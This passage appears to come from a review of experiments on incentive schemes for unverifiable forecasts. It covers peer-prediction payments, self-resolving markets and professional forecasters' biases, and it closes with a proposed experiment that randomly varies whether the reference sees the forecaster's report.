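| A player gains by breaking a unanimous answer | $0.90 | $0.80 | None | Under 5% |
| Unanimous answers pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | None | Under 2% |

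The second rule simply pays players for agreeing. Across both houses, 55% of the sweets are gummy bears, so gummy bears have a slightly higher prior probability. A player with M&M's should still put the chance that another player has M&M's at 59%, and does best to be honest if the others are. But players moved to reporting gummy bears, and some said afterwards that they had done so on purpose. They were moving from an honest equilibrium to an uninformative one that paid about 50% more. This differs from hedging, which pays even when the reference is honest.

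The last two rules removed the reward for unanimity, but players didn't become honest. More than half of the players under the third rule answered almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what to do. Under the fourth, many settled on "M&M's" even though their groups rarely agreed on it.

In a fifth version, people played alone for a fixed $0.90 per round, and two-thirds of them told the truth in every round. Under the first, third and fourth payment rules, 15% to 20% did. Gao, Mao and colleagues conclude that these payments may do harm when telling the truth is no harder than acting strategically.

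That condition matters because a sponsor's main reason to pay for agreement is to get people to do research, and reading the name of a sweet takes none. The instructions told players they could claim either sweet, and repeated rounds in a small group gave them time to find a profitable convention. A forecaster who answers a question once doesn't get that practice. The fixed-pay players also didn't see anyone else's reports, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payment.

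### A week of forecasts

In *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020) followed 891 Mechanical Turk workers for a week in October 2018. The workers gave probabilities for 18 events, such as bitcoin trading above $6,500 on the last day, and could update them at any time. One group earned money for accuracy when the week ended. A second earned money every day for agreement, under Shnayder and colleagues' multi-question method, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A third earned money for accuracy and saw their agreement ranking each day. A fourth earned half of their bonus for accuracy and half for agreement.

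| Payment | Workers | Average score of individual forecasts | Score of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 207 | 0.725 | 0.872 |
| Agreement | 220 | 0.720 | 0.834 |
| Accuracy, with daily ranks for agreement | 238 | 0.726 | 0.891 |
| Half accuracy, half agreement | 226 | 0.717 | 0.851 |

A perfect forecast scores 1. The combined forecasts use the 75 workers in each group who updated most often. Neither column shows a statistically significant difference between the groups, although paying for agreement lowered accuracy on some types of question with some ways of combining the forecasts. Workers paid daily for agreement did update their forecasts more often than those paid only for accuracy.

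Under the formula that Mandal and colleagues used, someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.75, and the average worker in every group did worse. If most people have little useful evidence, it is hard to tell whether a payment makes them hide it.

The workers didn't see each other's forecasts, though their daily payments or ranks gave them hints. The payment rule also differed from cross-entropy. It sorted probabilities into ten ranges and gave each pair of ranges a score of 0 or 1, so moving a report from 72% to 78% didn't change the score. The experiment therefore didn't test the hedging or misleading described earlier, and it couldn't have identified either one without data on what the workers believed.

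In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) found that payments based on other people's reports produced forecasts about as accurate as those from prediction markets on their live forecasting platform.

Peker tested effort and honesty more directly. In an experiment with a simple prediction task, the one-share market described earlier motivated people to seek information that took effort to get and to reveal it. In an online field experiment, people in the market were more likely to admit to socially stigmatised behaviour that they could safely have denied. But in that market a person can't earn anything on average by giving the common answer without looking for evidence, as they can when paid for closeness to a reference.

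### Markets that pay out at their own price

Traders in a self-resolving market can see earlier reports in the price, so the theory predicts that they may exaggerate to move later traders. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams ran a test in 2017 with six people, who traded in groups of three on the proportion of black balls in an urn. Each minute, the traders learned the colour of a ball drawn at random. In each of ten pairs of markets, one market paid according to the true proportion and the other according to its own closing price.

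Prices were equally volatile in the two kinds of market. The average squared error was 0.012 in markets that set their own payout and 0.033 in ordinary markets, where the payout depended on the truth. Most of this difference came from a single round, in which the true proportion was 28% and the ordinary market closed at 72%. Without that round, the averages would have been 0.013 and 0.014.

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say the study was too small for statistical tests. They knew which balls the traders had seen, so they could in principle have compared each trade with the evidence behind it, but they compared the markets' price paths, closing prices and accuracy instead. A market can close at a good price even if some traders exaggerate, as long as others correct them. The instructions also described the closing price as the market's judgment in light of the sampled balls, which may have encouraged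 traders to expect honesty from each other.

A later experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij found that the price paths of otherwise identical markets resembled each other significantly more than those of randomly paired markets. The average accuracy of the two kinds of market was practically the same. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that traders adopt a convention of betting on the question at face value because the question is the only thing they can all be expected to notice. This is consistent with the honest equilibrium of a self-resolving market, but it doesn't show how well the convention would survive a trader who deliberately tried to break it. The 2017 study left manipulation for later work.

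The traders may also have been honest because they didn't see an alternative. Four of the six people in the 2017 study could explain afterwards how the two payments differed, but one of those four had traded the same way under both because they weren't sure what else to do. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check and found only sparse, weak evidence of their effects on honesty. He mainly blames their complexity, since people can't respond to incentives they don't understand. When a payment rewards lying, though, confusion may help the sponsor by keeping forecasters honest. Forecasters who earn their living from such payments would have more reason to work out how much they could gain by lying.

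### Professional forecasters

Economists and financial analysts often publish forecasts where their competitors can see them. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) modelled two reasons forecasters might misreport. Those who want to seem talented will shade their forecasts toward the prior if clients take forecasts at face value. In a contest that only the most accurate forecaster can win, forecasters will exaggerate their differences from each other, because someone who says the same as everybody else is unlikely to win alone.

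These distortions look like hedging toward the prior and misleading the reference, but they have different causes. Neither requires payment for agreement, since the eventual outcome determines who looks talented or wins the contest. Forecasts that cluster together may also be honest, because professionals use the same data and learn from each other. And a forecaster can stand out from a consensus by claiming less certainty, for example by saying 60% when the consensus is 90%. Records of professional forecasts are therefore only indirect evidence about people paid to match a reference.

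The first experiment by Karger and colleagues was also a contest. Only five people out of more than 400 in each group won prizes, so participants needed an exceptional score to win. A risky forecast can raise the chance of such a score even when it lowers the expected score. The accuracy and matching groups faced the same kind of contest, which makes the comparison between them fairer, but neither group was paid the way the theory assumes.

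### Showing the report to some references and not others

None of these experiments randomly varied whether the reference saw the forecaster's report. An experiment could test both incentives at once by randomly varying this and giving participants private evidence of known strength.

For example, draws from an urn could recreate the earlier case with a prior of 70% and beliefs of 60% or 90%. The reference could be a computer program with one 70% signal, and participants could report any number from 60% to 90%. In one version, the program wouldn't receive the participant's report. Participants who believed 60% would then earn the most by reporting 69%, and those who believed 90% by reporting 73%. In the other version, the program would receive the report and treat it as honest, and everyone would earn the most by reporting 90%. Honest participants would report 60% or 90% in both versions,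 depending on their evidence.
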